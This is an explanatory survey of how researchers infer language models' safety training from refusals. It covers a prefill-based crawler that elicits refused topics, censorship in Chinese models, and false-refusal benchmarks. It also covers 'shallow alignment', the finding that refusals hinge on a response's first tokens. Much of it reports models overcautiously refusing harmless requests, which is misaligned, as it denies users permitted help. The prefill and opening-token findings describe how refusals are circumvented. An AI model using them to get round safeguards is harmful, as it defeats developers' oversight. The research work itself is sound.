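Rager and colleagues built a tool that looks for refused topics systematically. A web crawler follows links from page to page, and theirs moves from topic to topic in much the same way:

1. Starting from a generic phrase about sensitive subjects, the crawler gets the model to list related terms that it avoids, and keeps the first ten.
2. It discards duplicates. To do this, it translates Chinese terms into English and compares numerical representations of what the terms mean.
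3. For each new term, the model writes six ordinary one-sentence requests for help and then receives them as a user would send them. If the model refuses to write or answer at least three of the six, the term counts as refused.
4. The crawler adds refused terms to its collection, picks one at random and returns to the first step.

In the last step, a language model groups the remaining terms into topics. The crawler gets the lists in the first step by controlling how the tested model's response begins. Claude's API allowed this at the time, but the APIs for GPT, Gemini and Grok did not.

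The third step matters most because the model may freely discuss some of the topics it lists as ones it avoids. In an early version of this step, the researchers inserted each topic into a fixed question. That worked for subjects such as fraud and misinformation, but it missed refusals that depend on how the user asks, for example when a request leaves out necessary information. Having the model write varied requests solved much of this problem.

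Six requests is a small sample, though. If a model refuses 20% of all requests on a topic, it has about a 10% chance of refusing at least three of six. A search that tested 200 such topics would list about 20 of them as refused. The crawler would also miss about 7% of the topics that a model refuses 70% of the time. These figures treat the six responses as independent. Retesting every listed topic with new requests would remove most of the topics listed by chance.

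Rager and colleagues tested the crawler on Tulu 3 8B, an open model whose developers published its safety training data. The model was trained on this data to refuse requests on 36 topics. According to the paper's abstract, the crawler found 31 of them within 1,000 prompts, but the detailed results add up to 30, which matches the 83% reported elsewhere in the paper. The crawler found all 16 topics that involve harm, such as privacy violations and hate speech.

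Several of the six topics the crawler missed are types of request more than subjects. They include questions nobody can answer, demands for a certain style or length, and requests that treat the model as a person by asking it to describe a dream. A model asked what it avoids is unlikely to mention dreams. The researchers compared the crawler's findings with the training data, not with a separate measurement of the model's behavior, so it's also possible that Tulu never learned to refuse some of these requests.

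The 83% is recall, the share of trained topics that the crawler found. It doesn't count topics that Tulu refuses even though its training data never covered them. Those topics would cause serious errors in inferring training from refusals, because each would look like evidence of a training example that never existed.

Asking Tulu directly what it refuses worked almost as well, finding 28 of the 36 topics with fewer prompts. But direct questions to a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did not reveal the refusals about Chinese politics that the crawler found. A method that works on an openly documented model may therefore fail on one trained differently.

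The researchers also ran the crawler on Llama 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Haiku and R1-1776, the retrained DeepSeek model whose political refusals returned in its 8-bit version. All of these models refused similar crime-related topics, but they differed greatly on politics. DeepSeek-R1 refused terms including Xi Jinping, vaccination against COVID-19 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

Someone has to read the raw lists, because some entries are nonsense. DeepSeek's list includes "any possible problems". In the English translation of Llama's list, one entry is that the model can't provide information or tools on horses, which is a mistranslation of the Chinese word for a Trojan, a kind of malware.

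The crawler's design limits it to topics that the model can name. It would probably miss a refusal like DeepSeek's about the Great Wall, because a model is unlikely to list sightseeing among the subjects it avoids. The crawler's results also don't distinguish refusals that were trained deliberately from those that arose through unintended generalization.

An investigator who can't control how a response begins can still use most of this method. Candidate topics can come from direct questions to the model, published policies, user logs, accidental discoveries such as those in GlobeBench, or the results of crawling open models. The investigator can then remove duplicates and test each topic with ordinary requests.

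### Estimating how many topics are missing

Researchers can estimate how many refused topics a search missed by running a second, independent search and checking how many topics appear in both. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way. They catch, mark and release some fish, then check how many in a second catch have marks.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one search finds 40 refused topics, a second finds 35, and 28 topics appear in both. The second search found 28 of the first search's 40 topics, or 70%. If it also found 70% of all refused topics, the total must be 35/0.7 = 50. In general, the estimate is

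N = n₁n₂/m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of topics that the two searches found and m is the number in common. Together the searches found 40 + 35 − 28 = 47 different topics, so about three would still be missing. Allowing for chance, the total probably lies between 47 and about 54.

This calculation assumes that each search is equally likely to find every topic, and that finding a topic in one search doesn't make it easier to find in the other. Neither assumption is realistic. Almost any method will reveal that a model refuses requests about bombs, while a refusal about an obscure protest may appear only when someone asks about that protest by name. Both searches then find the same easy topics, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

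The error can be large. Suppose a model refuses 40 easy topics and 40 hard ones, and two searches both have a 90% chance of finding each easy topic and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. On average, each search finds 36 easy topics and 4 hard ones, and about 33 topics appear in both. The estimate is 40 × 40/33, or about 48, but the true number is 80.

In the Tulu results, for example, the crawler found 30 topics and direct questions found 28 of the same topics. The formula gives a total of 30 × 28/28 = 30, which would mean that the crawler had found everything. But Tulu's training data covered 36 topics, and neither method found the other six. Both methods relied on the model to name what it avoids, so they were likely to miss the same topics.

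When two searches use similar methods, it is safest to treat the estimate as a minimum, because both may miss the same topics. This is less likely when the searches draw on different sources, such as the model's own lists and a log of user conversations. But if one search concentrates on crime and the other on politics, the overlap will be small for that reason alone, and the estimate will be too high. The estimate also depends on what counts as the same topic. In the first example, if a stricter definition reduced the overlap from 28 topics to 24, the estimated total would rise from 50 to 58.

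### Political refusals in Chinese and American models

Pan and Xu made the most careful comparison of political refusals using a fixed list of questions. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, nearly all in the form "Please tell me about [a person, event, law or organization]". They drew the subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, events that the Chinese government had censored on social media, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that it had blocked individually.

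They asked four Chinese and five American models the questions. Most of the models were from 2023, and the newest, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, were from 2025. They ran 100 conversations with nearly every model, shuffling the questions each time. They identified refusals using key phrases and a length limit. This method matched human and language-model labels more than 90% of the time.

In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8%. Inaccurate responses were another sign of censorship, and a refusal map would count them as answers. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the GPT models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons.

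In a supplement, Pan and Xu break the refusals down by topic. BaiChuan refused most often on democratic movements, followed by ethnic issues such as the treatment of Uyghurs and Tibetans. It rarely refused questions about Chinese leaders and policies, and the other Chinese models were broadly similar. The overall refusal rates depend on the mix of questions. Of the 145 questions, 36 concern sovereignty issues such as Taiwan and Hong Kong and only 12 concern democratic movements, so BaiChuan's overall rate of 60% would have been higher with more questions about democracy.

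The low refusal rate for leaders also partly reflects the choice of questions. Before the analysis, Pan and Xu had classed 12 of the 17 questions on leaders and policies as less sensitive, and a request to introduce Xi Jinping can be answered with an official biography. The crawler's list of topics that DeepSeek-R1 refuses includes criticism of Chinese leaders. The two studies tested different versions of DeepSeek, but their findings are compatible, because a model can readily introduce a leader and still refuse to criticize one.

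Pan and Xu suspect that regulation causes the refusals. Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must screen and retrain their models to prevent illegal content. In one of two tests of other explanations, Pan and Xu compared refusals in Chinese and English. If Chinese training text were the main cause, refusals should be much more common in Chinese. The models generally refused more in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models.

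They also compared refusal rates on 30 less sensitive questions, chosen because the government permits some discussion of their subjects. The gap shrank considerably on these questions, but it should have persisted if Chinese models refused more because of weaker technology or different customers.

Neither test fully separates the effect of regulation from the effect of training text. Habits learned from Chinese text can carry over into a model's English responses, which would keep the difference between languages small. Decades of censorship have also removed much of the information about protests from the Chinese internet, but not the information about permitted subjects, so gaps in the training text should also make the sensitive questions harder to answer than the permitted ones. The key phrases that Pan and Xu used to detect refusals include the Chinese for "I do not know", so some of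 the refusals they counted may reflect real ignorance.

Other research suggests that censored text can also influence models outside China. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found evidence of censorship bias in every model it tested. Fortune (2026) reported on research in *Nature* that examined more than three million Chinese-language documents in an open training data set, with a focus on Chinese media. Fortune concluded that China's control of information may affect American models, but that the research did not show deliberate manipulation by Beijing. Since the American models in Pan and Xu's study refused almost nothing, any such influence probably affects what they write more than whether they answer.

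The timing of the rules offers some further evidence. The ChatGLM version in the study predates the rules and refused far less than the Chinese models released afterward. But ChatGLM also has academic origins, which could explain the difference. Pan and Xu treat the pattern as suggestive and say their study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals.

Even if regulation causes the refusals, a company could comply by training its model, by adding a filter, or both. Pan and Xu used APIs, where filters can still operate. In separate manual tests of chat products, they saw whole conversations censored, as when Ernie Bot told the user to change the subject and then erased the exchange. With the crawler, Rager and colleagues found political refusals in a version of DeepSeek whose weights are public, so an external filter is an unlikely explanation for those.

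## What false refusals show about the training examples

False refusals can help show what in a request the model reacts to, which the refusal rate for a topic doesn't show. Because the request is harmless, some feature other than harmfulness must have caused the refusal. An investigator can look for it by changing one feature at a time, as with the harmless controls in a refusal map.

### Pairs that differ in one feature

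A contrast pair is two requests that differ in only one feature. If a model answers one and refuses the other, that feature is the likely reason. Four features are especially useful to test.

| Feature that differs | First request | Second request |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful meaning | How do I kill a Python process? | How do I kill a person? |
| Alarming words | Which cleaning products should I never mix? | Which cleaning products are deadly when mixed? |
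| Stated purpose | Which cleaning products should I never mix? | The same question, with a sentence saying that the user is writing a safety leaflet |
| Topic | Which cleaning products should I never mix? | Which fabrics should I never wash together? |

The first pair follows an example in *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). A model with well-judged training should refuse only the second request. If it refuses both, it is probably reacting to something they share, such as the word "kill". Both requests are needed because a model that refuses everything would look perfect if tested only on harmful requests, as would a model that answers everything if tested only on harmless ones. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) therefore reports two refusal rates, each from 1,539 requests.

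It is hard to change only one feature of a question. "Deadly when mixed" is more alarming than "should never mix", but it also narrows the question to the worst combinations. Someone who hasn't seen the model's responses should check that the two versions still mean the same thing. It also helps to replace an unimportant word in a separate edit, to see how much the refusal rate moves with any change in wording.

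The analysis should compare the two versions within each pair. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports a small test of stated purpose that did this. Claude Haiku 4.5 received two versions of each request, four times each. One version would benefit other people, and the other would benefit only the user. The model refused 74.8% of the time when the request would help others and 76.5% of the time when it would help only the user. Of the 88 pairs with usable labels, 56 had the same refusal rate in both versions, 15 had a higher rate when the request would help others, and 17 had a lower one. If the beneficiary made no difference, the 32 pairs that differed would split at least as unevenly as 15 to 17 by chance 86% of the time. The test therefore gives no sign that the beneficiary affects Claude Haiku 4.5's refusals. A moderate effect is still possible,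 since the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −11 to +7 percentage points.

### Evidence on words, purpose and topic

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured the effect of single words on refusals in eight small and medium-sized open models. Adding an unrelated alarming word to the end of 130 requests that all eight models had answered raised refusal rates by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. In harmless requests that a model had refused, replacing one influential word with a synonym that had no harmful associations lowered refusal rates by 3 to 28 points, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2.

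The synonym test is a better guide to false refusals than adding words, because an added word can change what the request seems to mean. When Zhang and colleagues added ten especially alarming words to harmless requests, 98.6% of the resulting refusals treated the word as part of what the user wanted. The synonyms preserved the meaning and had a smaller effect, so a single word probably explains only some of the false refusals in most of the models.

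Models also differ in which words affect them. The researchers ranked more than 71,000 words by their effect on the internal state of one model, Qwen3.5-4B, and made similar rankings for the other seven. The correlation between Qwen3.5-4B's ranking and the others ranged from 0.36 to 0.76, where 1 would mean the same order. Because of these differences, outsiders can't rely on a word list from an open model when they study a closed one. They also can't measure the closed model's internal state, so they have to test the words they care about.

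There is little evidence on how a request's stated purpose affects refusals. *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more*, an informal experiment, tested four models on rewriting harmful requests as safe ones. Adding the phrase "for AI safety research" increased refusals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not refuse but gave worse or incomplete responses, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro may have refused more because their safety training included harmful requests that used research as an excuse. But the test used only 100 items, and newer models have since replaced all four.

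A request's topic can outweigh everything else, as it did when Claude Opus 4.7 refused most of the harmless protein-design requests. Under the four alternative system prompts that Weidener and colleagues tried, the model refused 83% to 100% of them. Replacing alarming words would probably not have helped much, because the harmless requests contained few.

### XSTest and OR-Bench

XSTest applies the idea of contrast pairs to ten types of harmless request, with 25 examples of each. Some types use a dangerous word in a harmless sense, as in "kill time" or "a can of coke". Others set the danger in a harmless context, such as a video game, or ask for a definition or a historical fact. Two types concern nonsensical discrimination, and two ask for personal details of public figures or fictional characters. Röttger and colleagues then edited these requests as little as possible to make them clearly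 unsafe. XSTest has fewer unsafe requests than harmless ones because each unsafe request in the discrimination and privacy types serves as the contrast for two harmless ones.

The 2023 scores are now only of historical interest, but the results still show how to read a pattern of false refusals. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the harmless requests and partly refused another 22%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 requests set in a harmless context. When asked about killing a character in a video game, it acknowledged that the question was about a game but still refused. GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4% of the harmless requests, and nearly all of those were questions about the private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number.

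Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that a model is too sensitive to certain words. This fits Llama 2 well, but GPT-4 answered the questions about killing time and shooting photos, so a broad rule about personal information better explains its refusals. Without the system prompt, Llama 2's full refusals fell from 38% to 14%, so more than half of them depended on the prompt as well as the training.

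*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger test written by language models. An open model with few safety restrictions wrote 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, then rewrote each one as five requests meant to be harmless but still likely to be refused. Three other models voted on whether each new request was safe, which left 80,000 harmless requests. A harder subset, OR-Bench-Hard, contains those that at least three of the largest or newest models refused. Another 600 harmful requests are included to detect models that answer everything.

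The table shows the percentage of harmless requests that six closed models refused in August 2026, according to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. FalseReject is a newer set of the same kind. The study sent each request once and counted a refusal only if two judges agreed.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 |
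| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 |

These figures leave out requests that a filter blocked, which for Claude Opus 5 were another 1.2%, 17.4% and 13.0%.

A rate of 0.4% on XSTest is one refusal in 250 requests, which is too few to show a pattern. XSTest is therefore no longer useful for inferring what these models learned, but its ten types are still a good plan for writing new pairs. The higher rates on OR-Bench-Hard don't show that developers trained on XSTest, because OR-Bench-Hard contains only requests that earlier models had refused.

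That selection also makes harmful requests more likely to end up in OR-Bench-Hard, because models are more likely to refuse them. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the requests that pass their vote could still be harmful. In a set of 80,000, that would be as many as 1,400, more than the 1,319 requests in OR-Bench-Hard. An investigator should therefore read a request in the hard set before treating its refusal as false.

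Among the 32 models that Cui and colleagues tested, those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The 2026 results are similar. The four models in the table with few or no filter blocks ranked in the same order on OR-Bench-Hard and HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. From most refusals to fewest, they were: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. A high rate of false refusals may therefore show only that a developer made its model stricter in general, so the specific harmless requests a model refuses are more informative than the number.

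### Predicting ChatGPT's refusals from the prompt

In an early study of what triggers refusals, *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Reuter and Schulze (2023) tried to predict from the words of a prompt whether ChatGPT would refuse it. They did not use paired prompts. They labeled 1,706 responses by hand, 985 of them to questions from the question-and-answer site Quora and most of the rest to requests about American political figures.

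The researchers counted 646 of the responses as refusals, but only 346 were outright rejections. Most of the others answered a different, more acceptable question or contradicted something the user had assumed. The researchers trained a classifier to recognize refusals with 96.5% accuracy and used it to label ChatGPT's responses to another 10,000 Quora questions. They then trained a second classifier on those questions to predict refusal from the question alone. It was 76% accurate on the hand-labeled Quora questions.

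About 400 of the hand-labeled questions were sincere and 600 were insincere, meaning that the user wanted to shock or make a point. ChatGPT complied with 93% of the sincere questions and 53% of the insincere ones, or about 69% overall, so a program that always predicted compliance would have been right that often. Predicting from the words of the prompt raised accuracy by only about seven percentage points.

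Reuter and Schulze examined a simpler classifier that gives each word or short phrase a weight. "Trump", "girls", "men", "indians", "muslims" and "stupid" were among the strongest predictors of refusal, while "what are" predicted compliance. The weights show which words tended to appear in questions that ChatGPT refused, but not whether ChatGPT reacted to those words. Reuter and Schulze acknowledge this for controversial figures, who may cause refusals themselves or may attract the kind of question that ChatGPT refuses.

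Such a list can be misleading. Suppose a model refuses 80% of insulting questions and 5% of all others, and ignores names completely. If 60% of the questions about a certain politician are insulting, the model will refuse half of all questions about that politician. If only 10% of the questions about other subjects are insulting, it will refuse 12.5% of the questions about those subjects. The politician's name will look like a strong predictor of refusal, although removing it from a question would not make the model any less likely to refuse.

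Swapping the name in an otherwise identical request would show whether the name affects refusal. Reuter and Schulze did this in their political requests, which put different figures into the same eight sentences, and they report that changing the person or group could turn an answer into a refusal. But they left these requests out when training their classifier to predict refusals, because the repeated sentences would have given words such as "statue" and "poem" too much weight. The published word lists for the Quora questions therefore cannot isolate the effect of a name.

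### What happens when researchers choose the training examples

Contrast pairs can show what a finished model reacts to. To learn why, researchers have to train models on different examples and compare the results.

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary training examples. To make the safety examples, they turned harmful questions from an Anthropic data set into instructions and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo write safe responses, most of which were refusals. Adding 500 to 1,000 of these examples made the model substantially safer. With 2,000, it responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless requests from an early version of XSTest. Those 2,000 examples were only about 9% of the training data, so a small share can be enough to cause this problem. They suspect that the data contained too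 few harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

They also found that examples phrased as questions did less to stop the model from following harmful instructions than examples phrased as instructions did. If a closed model refuses one form much more often than the other, its safety data may have contained more examples in that form.

*Refuse without Refusal* went further and changed only the responses to the safety requests. The researchers trained each of four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' data. A larger model rewrote each safety response to contain a refusal statement, the reasons for refusing, or both. Two further versions omitted the statement. In one, the reasons named the specific act the user had asked about, and in the other they referred only to "such a request".

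The table shows the percentage of requests that two of the models complied with. A high figure is good for the harmless requests from XSTest and bad for the harmful requests. The two figures for harmful requests come from different test sets, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct.

| Training responses | Llama 3.1 8B, harmless | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful | Mistral 7B, harmless | Mistral 7B, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
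| Statement and reasons | 39 | 2 and 2 | 49 | 1 and 0 |
| Statement only | 48 | 3 and 2 | 56 | 5 and 1 |
| Reasons only | 71 | 2 and 6 | 75 | 4 and 6 |
| General reasons only | 66 | 3 and 2 | 69 | 4 and 3 |
| Request-specific reasons only | 80 | 4 and 5 | 83 | 6 and 8 |

Removing the statement raised Llama's compliance with harmless requests from 39% to 71%, and making the reasons specific raised it to 80%. Compliance with harmful requests stayed between 2% and 6%. Since the requests were identical, the form of the responses must have caused the difference. The judge counted partial or overcautious answers as failures, so the 39% rate doesn't mean the model flatly refused the other 61%.

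The position of the statement also mattered. Llama complied with 39% of the harmless requests when the statement came at the beginning of the training responses, 58% when it came in the middle, and 60% when it came at the end.

Two more experiments suggest that repeated wording in the safety responses causes many of the false refusals. Using 15 different refusal statements instead of one standard form raised Llama's compliance from 39% to 55%. When every safety response began with "Thank you for asking!" and then gave only reasons, compliance was just 44%, although the phrase isn't a refusal. Only the safety responses began with it, so the model could learn it as a marker for requests that looked dangerous.

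The researchers also tested whether training could link a refusal statement to a particular word. They trained a separate model for each of the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". In the training data for the "shoot" model, for example, only the roughly 51 responses to requests containing "shoot" included a refusal statement, and the others gave only reasons. The researchers then tested every model on 50 harmless requests for each word.

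Compliance fell on the targeted word in all five cases. For "shoot" it fell from 88% to 72%, and for "money" from 60% to 36%. But compliance on the "money" requests also fell to 42% in the four models whose statements targeted other words, so only six points of the targeted model's 24-point drop are specific to "money". Measured against the other four models, the average effect across the five words is about 11 points. This is modest, but in each case the targeted model complied less often than any of the others, which is unlikely to be chance.

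These experiments are good evidence that standard refusal statements can cause false refusals, but weaker evidence about how large the effect is in a commercial model. The main results come from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, after a single short round of training in which a fifth of the examples concerned safety. Closed models go through much more training, and later stages may remove some of these false refusals or add new ones.

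### Refusals that spread from harmful requests

False refusals depend on the training requests as well as the responses. A harmful request usually contains plenty of harmless material, and a model that learns to refuse the whole request may learn to refuse the harmless parts too. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls these parts refusal triggers.

To find them, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from each training request and keep the rest. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. GPT-4o also wrote three more versions of each request, each further from the original. The first changed the wording but kept every person, object and action, the second could leave out one of these, and the third any number.

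The training minimized

L = α · (loss on harmful requests paired with refusals) + (1 − α) · (loss on harmless requests paired with answers),

where α sets the relative weight of the two parts. Before training, a version of Llama 3 without safety restrictions refused 4% of the triggers. After training with α = 0.2, it refused 71% of them. It also refused 71% of the first set of rewritten requests, 64% of the second and 45% of the third. New wording made almost no difference as long as the content stayed the same, but refusals became less common as the content moved away from the training request.

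An investigator can start with a harmless request that a closed model refuses, remove one detail at a time, and see when the refusals stop. If refusals gradually become less frequent as the request moves away from a particular combination of details, such as an office, a cabinet and documents, the training examples may have included a harmful request with those details. But the method shows only roughly what that request contained, and several training requests could produce the same pattern.

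Xue and colleagues also tested whether harmless examples work best when they resemble the harmful ones. They compared about 22,000 general examples with only 248 built from the triggers. The model trained with the general examples refused 99.9% of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, while the one trained with the matched examples refused 59%. On a set of school mathematics problems, the refusal rates were 96% and 1%. The matched examples made the model slightly less safe, as it complied with 8% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench instead of 1%.

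The exact rates deserve some skepticism because Xue and colleagues detected refusals by matching key phrases, and because a model that refuses nearly all school mathematics is far stricter than anything a company would release. Even with the matched examples, the model falsely refused many more OR-Bench-Hard prompts than before training, when the rate was 17%. Still, 248 matched examples prevented far more false refusals than 22,000 general ones, so the harmless examples' similarity to the harmful ones seems to matter more than their number.

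*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) found that refusals spread to similar requests during safety training. In one small model, the chance of refusing even an ordinary request reached about 10% in the early and middle stages. Some false refusals may therefore be left over from the learning process and not correspond to any particular training example.

### Reasoning back from false refusals

An outsider has to infer the training examples from the false refusals, and standard refusal statements are only one possible cause of those refusals.

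The odds that a model learned from standard statements, after we observe many false refusals, are

(odds beforehand) × P(many false refusals | standard statements) / P(many false refusals | other training).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of models trained on standard statements refuse many harmless requests, and 50% of other models do too. If an investigator initially thought it 50% likely that a developer used standard statements, seeing its model refuse many harmless requests should raise that estimate only to about 62%.

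The existing evidence suggests that the ratio is fairly low. In the experiments by Xue and colleagues, one model trained by reinforcement learning had no written refusals to copy, yet with general harmless examples its refusals on OR-Bench-Hard rose from 17% to 98%. Training on a standard refusal doesn't always cause many false refusals either. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) trained a model on one fixed refusal, and it refused only 9.2% of the harmless XSTest requests and 76% of the unsafe ones. Its judge defined refusal differently from the one in *Refuse without Refusal*, so the two results are not directly comparable. The finished models of 2023 even showed the opposite pattern. GPT-4 nearly always refused in the same few words and rarely refused harmless requests, while Llama 2 wrote longer and more varied refusals and refused harmless requests much more often.

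More specific observations are better evidence than the overall rate of false refusals. Standard statements become a more plausible cause if replacing one alarming word with a synonym reliably turns a refusal into an answer, and if false refusals follow the same template as justified ones. At least four other causes are worth considering, and each has different signs to look for.

If the training examples included **too few harmless contrast cases**, false refusals should cluster around subjects that also appear in harmful requests and become less common as requests move away from those subjects. Replacing a single word should have little effect, as it did in Xue and colleagues' first set of rewritten requests. A model that handles the familiar XSTest types well but fails on equally simple new types may have seen contrast cases only for the familiar ones.

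**Strict grading.** If a grader penalized any discussion of a subject, refusals should follow policy categories more closely than particular words, and the model should rarely offer the safe part of an answer. It may also show that it understood a request's harmless meaning and still refuse. OpenAI was able to test this cause directly in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) by training two models that were meant to differ only in whether safety training aimed at refusing or at giving a safe answer.

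The best sign that a model learned its caution from a teacher model is that both refuse the same unusual harmless requests, which most other models answer. Shared refusals of harmless requests that mention bombs or poison are weak evidence, because many models make those mistakes independently.

The refusal may reflect a deliberate policy. Anthropic, for example, could have decided that some harmless protein-design requests are too close to dangerous ones to answer. Refusals that persist across wordings and match a published rule would favor this explanation. The researcher who labeled the request harmless would then disagree with the developer about which requests the model should refuse.

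## What the first words of a response show

If a model begins its answer to "Which cleaning products should I never mix?" with "I cannot", it will almost certainly refuse. Safety training can therefore change a whole response by changing only its first few words. Experiments on open models suggest that much safety training works this way, which affects what an investigator can infer from a refusal.

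### How an opening shapes the rest

At each step, a language model reads the request and everything it has written so far, gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and picks one. The probability of a whole response y to a request x is therefore a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

After "I cannot", words such as "help" and "provide" are likely and a list of chemicals is unlikely, because people rarely write that they cannot do something and then do it. A base model learns this from ordinary text, before any safety training.

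Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, measured the effect in the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They paired each of 256 harmful instructions with a written refusal and harmful answer, and recorded the probability each model gave to each next token. The probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and then leveled off at around 0.5, which is high for open-ended text because many different words could come next. This happened with both refusals and harmful answers, so the models tend to continue whichever kind of response they have begun.

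Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model begins a refusal 5% of the time and completes 90% of the refusals it begins, so it refuses 4.5% of requests. If training raises the 5% to 95% without changing the model's predictions after the opening, the model refuses 85.5% of requests.

### Measuring the difference at each token

Researchers with access to both the base model and the finished model can check where in a response the two differ. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which at position t is

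Dₜ = Σᵥ p(v) · log[p(v)/q(v)].

Here p(v) is the probability the finished model gives to token v, and q(v) is the probability the base model gives it. Both models see the same request and preceding tokens. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and the result is zero only if the models make identical predictions.

Suppose a response to the cleaning question can begin only with "I" or "Never". The finished model gives these tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the base model gives them 20% and 80%. Using natural logarithms, the divergence is

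D₁ = 0.9 · log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.15.

Suppose also that the only possible tokens after "I" are "cannot" and "would". The finished model gives them probabilities of 95% and 5%, and the base model gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence at this second token is only about 0.02, so nearly all of the difference between the two models is in the first token.

### Shallow alignment

The idea that safety training mostly affects the opening of a response comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). When given 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a small Gemma model from Google began 96.7% with "I am unable".

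The researchers then gave the same instructions to the base version of Llama 2, which produced harmful responses 68.6% of the time. When they supplied the first words of a refusal and let the model continue, that rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words. An apology alone lowered it to 14.4%, while an apology followed by "but I cannot" lowered it to 2.1%. For Gemma's base model, the longer opening cut the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. These results suggest that both base models could already continue a refusal but rarely started one.

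This experiment shows that changing the opening would be enough to make a model look safe. To test whether developers' training had worked that way, Qi and colleagues took a harmful answer to each of the 330 instructions and calculated the divergence between the base and finished models at every token. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. They call this pattern shallow safety alignment, and training that produces it can fail when a response begins differently.

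*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also found, in a later model, that safety training changes early positions most. For Llama 3.1 8B, the divergence was about 1.8 at the start of responses to harmful requests and about 0.5 further in.

Learning to chat, follow instructions and format answers also contributes to the divergence, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of safety training. The evidence comes from models small enough to study easily, and refusals from newer closed models vary more in wording than Llama 2's did. A refusal in the first sentence doesn't show that a 2026 model's safety training is as shallow as Llama-2-7B-Chat's.

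### Why training concentrates on the opening

The way instruction tuning works partly explains this. For each token of a target response, training raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If a base model gives an opening "I" a probability of 5% and a later token 90%, the increases are proportional to 0.95 and 0.10.

Lyu and colleagues prove an idealized version of this for instruction tuning and for a common method of training on preference pairs. Their proof assumes that the base model becomes almost certain of each later token. They measured probabilities nearer 0.5, which would leave an average push of about 0.5 on later tokens. On these figures, training still pushes on later tokens, but less than on the first ones.

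Bach and colleagues add that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights that produce them receive corrections from many parts of the response. They also argue that a later token's training signal weakens as it passes through a longer context. These effects can't be the whole explanation, because they would occur in any training on long responses, and models do learn to write the later parts of essays and programs.

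Qi and colleagues point out that people who write example refusals put the refusal first, and that it would be unnatural to write half of a harmful answer and then decline. In reinforcement learning, once the model opens nearly every response to a harmful request with a refusal, the grader has almost no chance to penalize what would follow a harmful opening.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, turns this into a mathematical result. Young considers training that reduces the expected harm of the model's responses and penalizes moving too far from the base model. Let hₜ be the expected harm of the complete response, given its first t tokens. The contribution of position t to the gradient, the quantity that tells training how to adjust the weights, is

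Gₜ = E[Cov(hₜ, ∇ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))],

where E is an average over the model's own responses and Cov is the covariance. A position affects training only if choosing a different token there would change how harmful the response is likely to be. Once the first k tokens settle that question, every later position contributes exactly zero. Young calls the smallest such k the *harm horizon*.

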